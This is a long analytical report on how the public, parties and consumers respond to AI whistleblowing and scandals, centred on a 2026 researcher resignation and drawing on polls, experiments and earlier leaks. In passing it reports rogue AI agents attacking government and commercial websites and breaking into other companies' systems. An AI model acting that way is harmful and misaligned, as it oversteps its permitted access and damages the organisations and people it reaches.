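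The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 fits Birkland's definition of a focusing event better than Jacob Coxon's resignation does. Coxon's posts were sudden, but they reported no accident and almost no hidden facts. Interest groups still treated them much like a focusing event. *AI leaders clash over safety fears* (Martindale, 2026) reports that campaigners quoted him to recruit for a national walkout, while President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, dismissed the concerns as fearmongering.

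Governments also seem to do most of their work on an issue when public attention is near its peak. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested Downs's theory and found that organizational activity in the US government was highest when public concern was greatest or just after. Concern may not have caused the activity, since the same event could have prompted both. But the pattern suggests that a bill that isn't ready when attention peaks has a worse chance later.

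### How quickly interest fades

For the biggest American news stories of 2018, the median surge in Google searches lasted seven days from the first unusual rise, according to Axios' *What captured America's attention in 2018* (2019). Surges in 2019 lasted about as long.

Some interest lasts beyond the first week, though. *A two-phase model of collective memory decay with a dynamical switching point* (2022) uses daily views of English Wikipedia pages about five types of event. Views first fell exponentially, by about the same fraction each day. Then, 10 to 11 days after the peak for every type of event, they began to follow a power law, under which the fraction lost each day shrinks. For example, a hypothetical page that loses 30% of its views each day has just under 3% of its peak readership after 10 days, but many of those remaining readers may keep coming for months. Some interest in the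 real events also returned around their first anniversary.

Initial public interest in an event can fade just as quickly when the event is more serious. *Dynamics and Biases of Online Attention* (2016) reports that the first phase of interest in an aircraft crash ended after about 3 to 10 days, regardless of how many people had died. But for high-impact crashes, a bigger initial surge predicted more long-term interest. If leaks work the same way, a spectacular one won't stay in the headlines much longer than a minor one, but more people will stay interested afterward.

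No published search measure appears to cover all the leaks discussed here, so comparing them requires combining different kinds of evidence.

| Case | Measure | Early | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snowden, 2013 | Privacy behavior on Bing and Tor | Changed immediately | "Faded quickly" within eight months |
| Cambridge Analytica, 2018 | Belief that Facebook is committed to privacy | Fell from 79% to 27% within a week | Began to recover after two weeks |
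| Boeing 737 MAX, 2018–2019 | Americans familiar with the crashes | About half, May 2019 | 39%, December 2020 |
| Coxon, 2026 | Views of his posts on X | Over 100 million overnight | About 17 million a day over the next four days |

The last figure is a rough calculation. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a software blogger's post, gives a total of 169 million views by September 13. If that total covers the same posts as the overnight figure, at most 69 million views came in the following four days, and the daily rate fell by more than 80%. So attention to Coxon's warning probably faded about as fast as attention to other big stories.

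Coxon's thread drew an unusually large audience. According to paddo's calculation, it had 28 times as many views as Jan Leike's announcement of his resignation from OpenAI in May 2024. Leike had co-led the team responsible for controlling superintelligent AI, and he accused the company of neglecting safety. His complaint was similar to Coxon's, and his job was more senior. By this comparison, Leike's announcement drew about six million views in total, roughly a third of what Coxon was still getting each day after his peak.

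Coxon's message can't explain the difference. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, argues that the public was less receptive to earlier warnings. He thinks the Hugging Face attack and AI breakthroughs in mathematics had changed that by September. Garfinkle (2026), in *The AI apocalypse warning that finally went mainstream*, likewise argues that the message was old and people were now scared enough to believe it. Both wrote within a week of the resignation and relied on judgment rather than measurement. Polls partly support them. Americans had become more negative about AI since 2025, but Reuters and Ipsos detected no change just after the Hugging Face attack. Two colleagues also publicly backed Coxon within hours, and posts on X can spread for reasons that have little to do with public mood.

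Earlier warnings about human extinction made little impression on the public. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, looked at Google searches after several prominent warnings, including a 2023 statement signed by leading AI scientists and executives. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when the press covered suicides that families blamed on chatbots.

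### What keeps a story in the news

Snowden's documents gave reporters new stories for months before opinion turned against the surveillance program, so the long release may have mattered more than the first shock. Frances Haugen's documents also came out in installments, followed by a television interview and a hearing. Coxon had no documents to release. Someone who issues only a warning gives reporters most of the material on the first day, and further coverage depends on other people or events.

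Officials can extend news attention even without new facts. *Global Reactions to the Cambridge Analytica Scandal* (2019) identifies Zuckerberg's testimony to Congress and the closure of Cambridge Analytica as major subjects of tweets about the scandal. Trust in Facebook's privacy promise fell again after the hearing, which came more than three weeks after the first stories, when one would expect interest to be low. Trials can extend attention for years. The tobacco documents reached jurors in 1996, two years after they leaked, and Meta's internal research reached jurors in 2026, more than four years after Haugen's disclosures.

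Election campaigns help keep public attention on a story, but only until the vote. Axios cites the migrant caravans of 2018 as a story that kept a fairly steady share of attention, and Trump talked about them constantly before that year's midterms. In 2026, data centers gave candidates a reason to keep talking about AI until the election on November 3. Candidates no longer have that reason, at least until the next campaign.

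Further incidents involving AI agents seem to have done the most to keep AI in the news after Coxon's posts. Two weeks after Coxon resigned, *Patience on AI* (Patience, 2026) was still describing the resignation's effects on Congress, the British Parliament and share prices. AI was still a leading story a month after the resignation, but by October 7 the summary in *The AI Narrative Has Shifted* (Battelle, 2026) started with "swarms of rogue agents" that had attacked government and commercial websites.

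This makes his long-term influence hard to judge. The incidents would have made news without him, but reporters and politicians may have taken them more seriously because he had just warned about the companies responsible.

### When everyone reads the warning

Polls taken after a leak can't easily separate how many people noticed it from how it affected those who did. Experiments ensure that people notice the message by showing it to every participant in a group.

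Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online survey experiments. Participants saw headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its present harms or emphasized its benefits. The catastrophe headlines raised concern about catastrophic risks without reducing concern about present harms such as bias and misinformation. Even people who had just read about extinction cared more about other dangers. Hoes, quoted in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, puts the total sample at 10,800 and says that people "consistently prioritize current threats" over distant ones. So a warning like Coxon's can probably add to people's worries without replacing existing ones.

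A campaign-oriented test by Trippenbach and colleagues supports the same conclusion. On October 20–21, 2025, they had 1,063 Americans compare messages by how strongly each would move them to act, for example by signing a petition or writing to a representative. There were 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least persuasive of four messages each time, so a typical participant judged every message about three times. Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by messages about children, and those about existential risk scored lowest.

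That ranking doesn't show that warnings about extinction fail to persuade anyone. Participants had to choose a least persuasive message each time, even if they found all four convincing, and the test had no control group. The researchers work for organizations that run or advise campaigns, and they were arguing for a change of strategy. They also ran the test before AI agents started breaking into other companies' systems, and those break-ins may have made loss of control seem less abstract.

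People can change their minds a lot after a longer discussion. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes identical surveys taken before and after a March 2026 talk and debate at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. Among the 89 people who completed both surveys, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. Of those who knew little about the subject beforehand, 60% raised their estimate and nobody lowered it, while 20% of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it.

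The participants had chosen to spend an evening on AI risk, and half of them already put the chance of disaster at 50% or more. There was no comparison group, so we also can't tell how much of the change came from the arguments and how much from answering the same questions again among worried people. Still, if the difference between newcomers and experts holds more widely, warnings most affect the people least likely to seek them out, so the amount of news coverage matters a great deal.

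The Cambridge Analytica article that Culpepper and colleagues tested raised American support for regulation by 0.32 points on a five-point scale. Only 21% of Americans said they had heard "a lot" about Haugen's testimony. If news coverage had the same effect on that 21% and none on everyone else, average support would rise by 0.32 × 0.21 ≈ 0.07 points, which would be hard to detect in an ordinary poll. The real effect could be smaller, because people who follow such news closely may already support regulation.

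Participants in forced-exposure experiments also usually answer within minutes, before they have talked to friends or heard a politician attack the speaker. An experiment that uses one message can't reproduce weeks of repeated coverage, which might have a larger effect than a single article.

No published experiment appears to have tested whether a warning about AI is more persuasive when it comes from an insider. The closest is *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), which randomly assigned AI experts to read one of four texts, including one by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and one by Stuart Russell, a university professor. But the texts made different arguments in different styles, so we couldn't attribute any difference in readers' reactions to Aschenbrenner's time at OpenAI. A proper test would give everyone the same text and vary only whether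 it was attributed to a current employee, a former employee, a professor or a competitor. It should also include ordinary people, who may care more than experts about who is speaking.

### How people take cues from party leaders

Few people have time to study surveillance law or AI safety, so many rely on politicians they trust, which political scientists call taking a cue. In experiments published in 2003, the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen showed American students a generous or a strict welfare policy and told some of them which party supported it. Liberal students favored even the strict policy if they believed Democrats did, and conservative students favored the generous one if they believed Republicans did. Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope later told some survey respondents that Trump took the liberal position on an issue and others that he took the conservative one. Strong Republicans tended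 to follow him either way.

More news coverage doesn't necessarily reduce the effect of party loyalty. In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), John Zaller argued that attentive citizens move together when leaders of both parties agree, but that the most attentive move furthest apart when leaders disagree, because they are the most likely to hear their own side's message and recognize the other side's.

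Views of WikiLeaks changed when its disclosures began to help Republicans. In 2010 it published US military records and diplomatic cables, and politicians in both parties condemned it. Peter King, a senior House Republican, wanted the government to designate it a terrorist organization. In 2016 it published emails stolen from Democrats, and Trump told a rally, "I love WikiLeaks!"

YouGov and *The Economist* polled people on whether they viewed WikiLeaks favorably. In June 2013, unfavorable views among Republicans exceeded favorable ones by 47 points. By December 2016, favorable views led by 27 points, a swing of 74 points. Among Democrats, the unfavorable lead grew from 3 points to 28. The leaks themselves had also changed, so cues from party leaders don't explain the whole shift. A Republican could decide without any cue from Trump that emails embarrassing Hillary Clinton were worth reading.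 But many people evidently cared less about principles of secrecy than about whom the leaks hurt.

The Ukraine whistleblower case of 2019 is a harder test because documents quickly supported the main claim. An anonymous intelligence official complained that Trump had pressed Ukraine's president to investigate Joe Biden, a likely election rival. On September 25 the White House released a record of the two presidents' phone call, which showed Trump asking for the investigation.

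Quinnipiac had just finished a poll in which 37% of voters wanted Congress to impeach Trump and remove him from office. In its next poll, released on September 30, the figure was 47%. Support among Democrats rose from 73% to 90%, while only 7% of Republicans agreed. By mid-December, after weeks of televised hearings, national support was 45%. The House impeached Trump that month, and the Senate later acquitted him, with one Republican voting to convict.

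Voters in both parties probably took cues from their leaders. House Speaker Nancy Pelosi had resisted impeachment until she announced an inquiry on September 24, between the two polls, so some Democrats may have been responding to her as well as the evidence. Republican leaders defended the call. The question in these polls, whether to remove a president, is much more partisan than whether the whistleblower was right to complain. Even so, the results show that checkable evidence and months of attention can mobilize one party's voters while barely moving the other's.

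### Is AI becoming a party issue?

Before ChatGPT came out, Republicans were more worried about AI than Democrats were. The table shows Pew's question about concern and excitement beside a newer one from AP-NORC.

| Answer | Republicans (%) | Democrats (%) |
|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited (Pew, November 2021) | 45 | 31 |
| More concerned than excited (Pew, June 2025) | 50 | 51 |
| AI is developing too fast (AP-NORC, September 2026) | About 50 | About 75 |

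Democrats' concern rose by 20 points between the Pew polls, closing the partisan gap. The large gap in September 2026 looks like the start of a split in the opposite direction, but AP-NORC asked a different question, and people who are equally worried about AI can disagree about whether to slow it down.

Other results from the September poll suggest this was happening. Ortutay and Sanders report that most people in both parties considered it important for the government to keep AI under human control and to protect workers. Republicans gave more importance than Democrats to economic growth and competition with China, and less to the environment. Trump's main argument against slowing down was that China would get ahead, so the parties differed most on the trade-offs he and other politicians were emphasizing. Republicans' general suspicion of regulation could have produced a similar pattern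 without him.

His influence had limits. About half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast, even though he had spent two weeks arguing against a slowdown. Among all adults, 67% disapproved of how he was handling AI. The interviews ended on September 28, the day before he signed a voluntary safety accord with AI companies, and Republicans may since have followed him toward a milder position.

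Neither party had established itself as the one to trust on AI. About four in ten adults trusted neither, and nearly two in ten trusted both equally. Only about half of Democrats and half of Republicans thought their own party would handle AI better, according to Ortutay and Sanders. That leaves people freer to judge a disclosure for themselves, but either party could also claim the issue.

The cues from politicians and the press were mixed as well. The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) describes three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate supporting the same legislation after Coxon's posts. Conservative websites didn't agree on how to treat the resignations. In Townhall's *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher*, Bolt (2026) wrote that Coxon's story had become "a lot more complicated." Two days later, its sister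 site RedState published *Second Anthropic Researcher Abruptly Quits* (Becker, 2026), whose headline called another researcher's next move "a Major Red Flag for AI." Two articles are thin evidence, but conservative coverage would probably have been more consistent if the Republican Party had a settled position.

AI was not yet a party issue in the way surveillance or impeachment had been. Opinion had begun to divide by party over regulation and the speed of AI development, but much less over whether AI could be dangerous. AP-NORC would need to repeat its question and report the results by party for us to know whether the gap is growing.

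A disclosure would be most likely to divide people if it implicated a politician. If a leak showed that the White House had pressed a lab to skip a safety test, Democrats would have a reason to demand an investigation, and many Republicans would probably defend the president or doubt the source, as they did in 2019. A leak about a chatbot suppressing conservative opinions would probably divide people the other way. The test of a message attacking Haugen as a partisan suggested that the whistleblower's politics could matter too.

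Evidence of harm to children is less likely to split the parties, judging by the Senate's near-unanimous support for the Kids Online Safety Act. The same may be true of a leak about AI helping someone build a biological weapon. In the test by Trippenbach and colleagues, messages about weapons of mass destruction appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest participants, which suggests such a leak could alarm Republicans as well as Democrats.

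Congressional hearings could draw attention to AI but also make it a more partisan issue. Democrats won control of Congress in November, so from January they can call insiders to testify and put AI back in the news. If Republican lawmakers join in, as they did when Haugen testified, the hearings could raise concern in both parties. If Democrats use the hearings mainly to attack Trump's record on AI, they may hold the public's attention longer but lose many of the Republicans who now agree with them.

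## How repeated scandals and personal cost shape the response

Congressional hearings could put AI back in the news in 2027, but people who have seen several scandals may react less to the next one. Those who do react still have to decide whether acting is worth the trouble. Both problems help explain why anger at a company often doesn't change how many people use its products.

### Why a later scandal may get a weaker response

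Suppose a leak about an AI lab barely moves the polls, although a similar leak two years earlier caused an uproar. People may have grown bored and stopped following such stories. They may have come to expect misconduct, so the news doesn't surprise them. Or they may feel digital resignation, meaning they still object to the company's conduct but think they can't change it.

| Explanation | Attention to the news | Opinion of the company | What might revive a response |
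|---|---|---|---|
| Boredom | Falls | Changes little, because people miss the news | A new kind of story |
| Updated expectations | Can stay high | Already low, so it barely moves | Evidence of something worse than people assumed |
| Digital resignation | Can stay high | Low, and may keep falling | A way to act that seems likely to work |

Whether people are bored or already expect the worst of AI labs matters to anyone trying to mobilize them. Bored people will ignore a campaign's message, but people who expect the worst may be ready to join without another leak. A poll about trust could show no change in either case, so a pollster would also have to ask whether people had heard about the leak, whether it surprised them, and whether they thought they could make a difference.

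### Scandal fatigue in European elections

The largest study of repeated scandals, Kumlin and Esaiasson's *Scandal Fatigue* (2009), concerns politicians. It used election reports in two political science journals to identify elections in 19 Western European countries that involved a major scandal between 1977 and 2007. Few elections involved one in the late 1970s, but 40–50% did by the end of the period. The study then used the European Union's regular opinion surveys to measure how satisfied people were with democracy some months after voting.

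In their model, the effect of a new scandal election on satisfaction depends on how many the country has already had:

effect = −0.25 + 0.09 × (number of earlier scandal elections)

A country's first scandal election lowers satisfaction by 0.25 points, about a third of the typical variation between individuals. The drop shrinks to 0.16 points at the second scandal election and 0.07 at the third, and it disappears by the fourth.

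In the published version of *Scandal Fatigue* (2011), Kumlin and Esaiasson attribute the decline to changes in the scandals rather than to people reacting less to a given type. In the working paper, scandals involving several parties lowered satisfaction by 0.40 points, with no sign of the effect fading. Those scandals hadn't become much more common, but scandals about a single politician had. If journalists cover more minor affairs, the average effect shrinks even if nobody becomes more tolerant of serious ones. Kumlin and Esaiasson also suggest that people may have started to question whether a story was relevant and why journalists were pushing it.

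Satisfaction with democracy is different from anger at a company, so this pattern may not apply to AI. If it does, evidence that several labs had hidden the same danger should have a longer-lasting effect than a series of stories about one executive. Less attention to a later leak doesn't necessarily show habituation, because that leak may have been less serious.

### When repetition dulls anger and when it adds blame

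Hearing about a scandal many times may convince people that it happened while making them care less. For *Repeatedly Encountered Descriptions of Wrongdoing Seem More True but Less Unethical* (2023), Pillai, Fazio and Effron texted 607 Americans headlines about corporate wrongdoing as they went about their lives. After 15 days, the participants rated the acts they had read about repeatedly as less unethical than acts they were reading about for the first time, and they found the repeated headlines more believable.

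But a new offense by the same company gives people information that a repeated headline doesn't. In *Impact of Past Crises on Current Crisis Communication* (2004), the communication scholar Timothy Coombs found that people thought worse of an organization in a crisis if they learned it had been through similar ones before. They could no longer attribute the latest crisis to bad luck. A run of separate disclosures about an AI lab might therefore increase blame even as people tire of each story. Neither experiment measured whether anyone later joined a protest or boycott.

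Jacob Coxon's posts drew far more attention than similar warnings two years earlier, so the public doesn't seem to have grown bored of AI warnings between 2024 and 2026. People could still start to tune them out, especially if insiders keep issuing the same warning without new evidence.

### People who still care but have given up

Nora Draper and Joseph Turow developed the idea of digital resignation to explain why people who say they value privacy do so little to protect it. *The corporate cultivation of digital resignation* (Draper and Turow, 2019) describes people who want to control what companies know about them but feel unable to. It treats this resignation as a rational response to surveillance and argues that companies encourage it through routine practices. For example, a long privacy policy full of jargon can convince readers that trying to understand it is pointless.

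An earlier survey suggests that the feeling is common. In *The Tradeoff Fallacy* (2015), Turow, Hennessy and Draper classed 58% of the Americans they surveyed as resigned, because these people said they wanted control over what marketers could learn about them but had come to accept having little. People who knew more about how companies use data were more likely to be resigned. Knowledge may not have caused the resignation, but a whistleblower's disclosure that explains a company's power in detail could leave people feeling more helpless if it doesn't also show them something they can do.

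*The corporate cultivation of digital resignation in policymaking* (2024) extends the idea of resignation from users to government. Lawmakers can presumably give up too, which could weaken the indirect route to policy.

### What people did after a data breach

Data breaches provide a useful test because companies have to tell the people affected, so awareness doesn't depend on following the news. *Consumer Attitudes Toward Data Breach Notifications and Loss of Personal Information* (Ablon, Heaton and colleagues, 2016) reports a survey of 2,038 American adults, conducted for the research organization RAND in May and June 2015. Of these, 998 remembered receiving at least one notice that a company had lost their data, and they described what they did after the most recent one.

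| Response to the company | Share of those notified (%) |
|---|---|
| Stopped dealing with it | 11 |
| Gave it less business | 23 |
| Gave it the same amount of business | 65 |
| Gave it more business | 1 |

Only one in nine left, although about a third punished the company to some degree. These figures are self-reported and may be incomplete or exaggerated.

Of these customers, 77% were satisfied with how the company had responded, so the low figure probably doesn't reflect resignation. Many also took steps that required little effort. Among people whose company offered free credit monitoring or similar help, 62% accepted, and 51% of everyone notified changed a password or PIN. Only 22% did nothing. Most of these customers seem to have thought that the company had dealt with the problem, perhaps because it had told them about the breach and offered something to make up for it. An AI lab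 that denies an insider's claims or attacks the insider might not get the same goodwill.

Ablon and colleagues raise the possibility that people were becoming desensitized, since just over half of those notified of a breach in the previous year had received two or more notices. But the survey asked in detail only about the latest breach, so we can't tell whether people reacted more strongly to their first.

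Responses to health data breaches show that people are less likely to leave a company when leaving is difficult. Among those who put a price on the trouble a breach had caused them, the median was $500 overall and $1,000 when the breach involved health information. Yet only 27% of people who lost health information left the company or gave it less business, compared with 37% of those who lost credit card details. Changing doctors or insurers is much harder than trying another store, and one person explained, "I cannot change my health insurance."

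### The price of acting

The perceived personal cost of a disclosure consists of the harm people expect to suffer and the sacrifice they would have to make to respond. Economists have measured this sacrifice in several experiments, and even a small sacrifice or reward can outweigh a principle people say they hold.

Athey, Catalini and colleagues (2026), in *The Digital Privacy Paradox and Choice Architecture*, report an experiment they ran while introducing a digital wallet to thousands of MIT students. They asked students for their friends' email addresses and offered some students, chosen at random, a pizza to share. Those offered pizza were much less likely to protect their friends by giving invalid addresses.

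The researchers also changed the order in which they listed the digital wallets. This affected which one students chose, and their choices often conflicted with what they had said about privacy. Giving students more information about the privacy trade-offs didn't bring their choices closer to their stated preferences.

An email address isn't very sensitive, particularly among students at the same university, so the pizza result doesn't show that people would betray their friends over something serious. The wallet finding is more relevant to AI. Someone who distrusts a lab may still use its assistant because it is listed first in a menu or came with their phone, and another disclosure about the lab wouldn't change that.

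People want far more than a pizza to give up a service they use every day. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2019) recruited 2,743 American Facebook users in autumn 2018, about six months after the Cambridge Analytica story broke. They asked each for the lowest payment they would accept to deactivate their account for four weeks. The researchers set their offers independently of these answers, so nobody could get more money by exaggerating. The median answer was $100 and the mean was $180.

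They then paid a random group of the users who would accept less than $102 to deactivate. Over 90% stayed off as agreed. The paid group gained an hour a day on average, reported being slightly happier, and knew less about the news. About 80% said the break had been good for them.

People seem to overestimate how much they will miss Facebook, but only somewhat. The break lowered the payment they wanted for another four weeks by up to 14%. Nine weeks after the experiment, 5% still had their accounts deactivated. The participants were younger and more left-leaning than the average Facebook user, and people often demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it, so $100 is a rough guide. But organizers of a Facebook boycott ask people to give it up without payment. Users gave up much less by switching from ChatGPT to a free competitor, which helps explain why that boycott attracted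 as many people as it did.

### Wanting a platform gone but staying on it

Some people stay on a platform that they wish didn't exist. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2024) studied this among more than 1,000 US college students in 2023, using real payments to measure how much they valued four weeks of TikTok or Instagram in three situations. In the first, a student would leave alone. In the second, the researchers had also asked the other participants at the student's university to leave in return for money. In the third, all participants there, including the student, would leave together.

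| Average for current users | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment wanted to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment wanted to leave when others had also received an offer | $39 | $37 |
| Amount they would pay for everyone to leave | $24 | $6 |
| Share who would pay something for everyone to leave | 60% | 46% |

The average TikTok user would pay $24 for a campus where nobody used the app. If such a campus is worth $0 to her, her present situation is worth −$24. Leaving alone would make her another $55 worse off, at −$79, because she would miss what everyone else was seeing and discussing. She is therefore trapped into staying, even though she would rather nobody used TikTok. For Instagram, staying is worth −$6 and leaving alone is worth −$53.

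Only 5% of students wanted a world without navigation apps, so a general dislike of technology companies doesn't explain these results. Among users who would rather not have the platform, 76% on Instagram and 40% on TikTok mentioned fear of missing out when asked why they still used it.

The exact amounts are less certain. Only about half of the students who started the surveys agreed to take part in the deactivation study, and those who did may have been unusually keen to escape social media. The researchers also said that the mass deactivation would go ahead only if they recruited two-thirds of the students at a university, and participants in the Instagram study put the chance of that at about 45% on average.

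This result favors regulation over a boycott. A boycott requires each TikTok user to go from −$24 to −$79 and hope that enough others follow, while a rule that applied to everyone could take them straight to $0. Another damaging leak might lower their opinion of the company, but leaving alone would be just as isolating. Low participation in a boycott is therefore poor evidence that people oppose stricter rules.

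A pledge that takes effect only when enough people have signed, much like the two-thirds threshold in the experiment, could also solve the problem. But someone would have to organize it and keep people from drifting back.

The case for regulation doesn't extend to a ban, because 40% of the TikTok users wouldn't have paid anything to get rid of the app. In *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) mainly recommend restricting features that disadvantage people who stay away, such as TikTok's practice of hiding comments from people without an account. They also consider taxes but doubt that broad limits on adults make sense. Some of them founded a company that organizes group breaks from social media, which gives those founders a commercial interest in the idea that people want to leave together.

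A chatbot is less of a social trap, but competition could still create a similar problem. A freelancer who gives up AI on principle may lose clients to others who work faster with it, even if they would all prefer that nobody used it. AI labs make a similar argument when they say that slowing down alone would only let a competitor get ahead. If they are right, public pressure on one lab would achieve less than a rule covering all of them.

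### Which harms have led people to organize

People are more likely to organize when they expect a harm to affect them personally, but fear alone doesn't predict who acts. Most Americans told pollsters in September 2026 that they were concerned about human survival, yet very few protested.

| Expected harm | Who expects to suffer it | Organized opposition |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control over AI | Everyone, at an unknown time | Small protests and a lightly attended walkout |
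| Lost jobs | Workers in particular occupations | Mostly unions, including a 148-day writers' strike in 2023 |
| Harm to children | Families, often with an identifiable victim | Bereaved parents' campaigns and family lawsuits |
| Local data centers | Neighbors and electricity customers | Hundreds of local groups and dozens of ballot measures |

A hypothetical calculation illustrates why someone might fight a data center but not a superintelligence. Suppose a resident expects the data center to cost her $3,000 in higher bills and lost property value. If speaking at a council meeting raises the chance of stopping it by one percentage point, her expected benefit is 0.01 × $3,000 = $30, which might be enough to justify spending an evening there.

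Now suppose that marching against superintelligence lowers the chance of a fatal catastrophe by one in a billion. Even if she values her own survival at $10 million, her expected benefit is one cent. If she gives equal weight to the survival of the other eight billion people, the benefit rises to about $80 million, so an altruist could have an excellent reason to march. But she would have to believe in an effect she could never observe, whereas at the council meeting she can watch the vote.

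### Data centers and organized opposition

Opponents of data centers have stopped or slowed many projects. The most widely cited counts come from Data Center Watch, a research project run by an AI security company. Its first count, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, covered about two years.

| Period | Projects blocked or delayed | Value | Opposition groups |
|---|---|---|---|
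| About two years before the first report | — | $64 billion | 142 in 24 states |
| End of 2025 | — | — | 396 |
| January–March 2026 | At least 75 | About $130 billion | 833 in 49 states |
| April–June 2026 | 45 | $68 billion | — |

Fortune (2026) gives the number of groups for the end of 2025 and March 2026, and TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reports the totals for the second quarter. All of these figures predate Coxon's resignation.

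The dollar values make the opposition look more effective than it was. In the first count, opponents had blocked only $18 billion of the $64 billion in projects and delayed the rest, and a delayed project may still go ahead. A few very large proposals can also dominate a quarter's total, so the drop by almost half between the first two quarters of 2026 is hard to interpret. Developers may have become better at winning approval, and TechRadar's *59% of American oppose AI data centers being built in their community* reports that they had begun to fight back with some success.

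The growth in the number of groups is harder to dismiss. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) says that communities had by then adopted a "playbook" for opposing projects. This is the opposite of habituation, because each new proposal gave opponents a chance to copy what had worked elsewhere. The state-by-state spread suggests that many did.

Their reasons were mostly practical, including electricity bills, water, noise and property values. Lorraine McAvoy, a resident quoted in Fortune, said the cost of upgrading a utility's equipment for a developer "goes to the people, the consumers of the utility." Residents like her didn't need a whistleblower to learn about the projects, because developers have to seek permission for large buildings and neighbors can see them going up.

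Acting was also easy. Opponents had an official to persuade, a date for the hearing and neighbors who shared the problem. People in these cases both expected harm and found it easy to act, so we can't tell which mattered more. But campaigners worried about loss of control could at least try to make acting easier, for example by asking people to contact a particular committee before a particular vote. Blocking a data center, however, does little to make AI safer if the developer builds it in the next county.

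Concern about children's safety has led to fewer local groups but more laws. Bursztyn and colleagues count nine states that had passed bills to regulate social media for minors by late 2025, and 34 that restricted phones in schools by early 2026. Although these laws mostly concern older technologies, they suggest that if a whistleblower revealed that chatbots were harming children, parents, schools and state officials would already know what to ask for.

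Fear of losing work has so far led to organized action mainly where unions already existed. The Hollywood writers who walked out in 2023 were also fighting over pay, and their union could call about 11,500 people out on strike. Office workers with the same fear usually have no union to join.

### A worker who can't switch

Suppose Dana handles claims at an insurance company that pays an AI lab $30 a month for each of its 1,000 employees. A former employee of the lab leaks documents showing that it hid a failed security test. Dana reads the coverage, believes it and cancels her own $20 subscription. She still uses the lab's product every day at work because her employer requires it.

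If refusing gave her a 10% chance of losing her job, and finding another would cost her $15,000 in lost pay, the expected cost of refusing would be $1,500. The lab would lose at most $360 a year, and probably nothing, because her employer would still be paying for her license. In the breach survey, a respondent whose employer's site had been hacked described a similar position: "there was nothing any of us could do but wait and see."

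Dana could instead ask her colleagues to act with her. If 200 of them signed a letter asking management to review the contract, the company would be unlikely to fire them all, so each would risk less. The lab would also have more to lose, since the whole contract is worth $360,000 a year. Management could demand an outside audit without giving up the product. Dana's opinion of the lab would not have changed, but acting on it would be less risky and might achieve something.

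US labor law gives such a group some protection, because most private-sector employees may jointly raise concerns about their working conditions, even without a union. It's less clear that this covers a complaint about a supplier's ethics, so the group would be safer linking the complaint to its own work, for example if staff have to enter their personal data into an insecure system.

Dana would appear in the lab's usage figures as a loyal daily user throughout, while a pollster would count her as a critic. Neither the figures nor the poll would show whether she was resigned or just unwilling to risk her job. Her employer could find out by approving a second AI product. If she switched the same day, the risk to her job had been holding her back. If she stayed, she might have given up caring which company got her data, or she might not have cared as much as she told the pollster.

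Researchers have only begun to study digital resignation at work. *An organisational cultivation of digital resignation* (2021) examines how employees felt their company's use of Workplace, a Facebook product for employers, affected their privacy and the boundary between work and home. Similar research on compulsory AI tools would help show how much distrust among workers is hidden by the labs' growing sales to businesses.

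Some workers have already negotiated the right to refuse to use AI. The contract that ended the 2023 writers' strike says a studio can't require a writer to use AI software.
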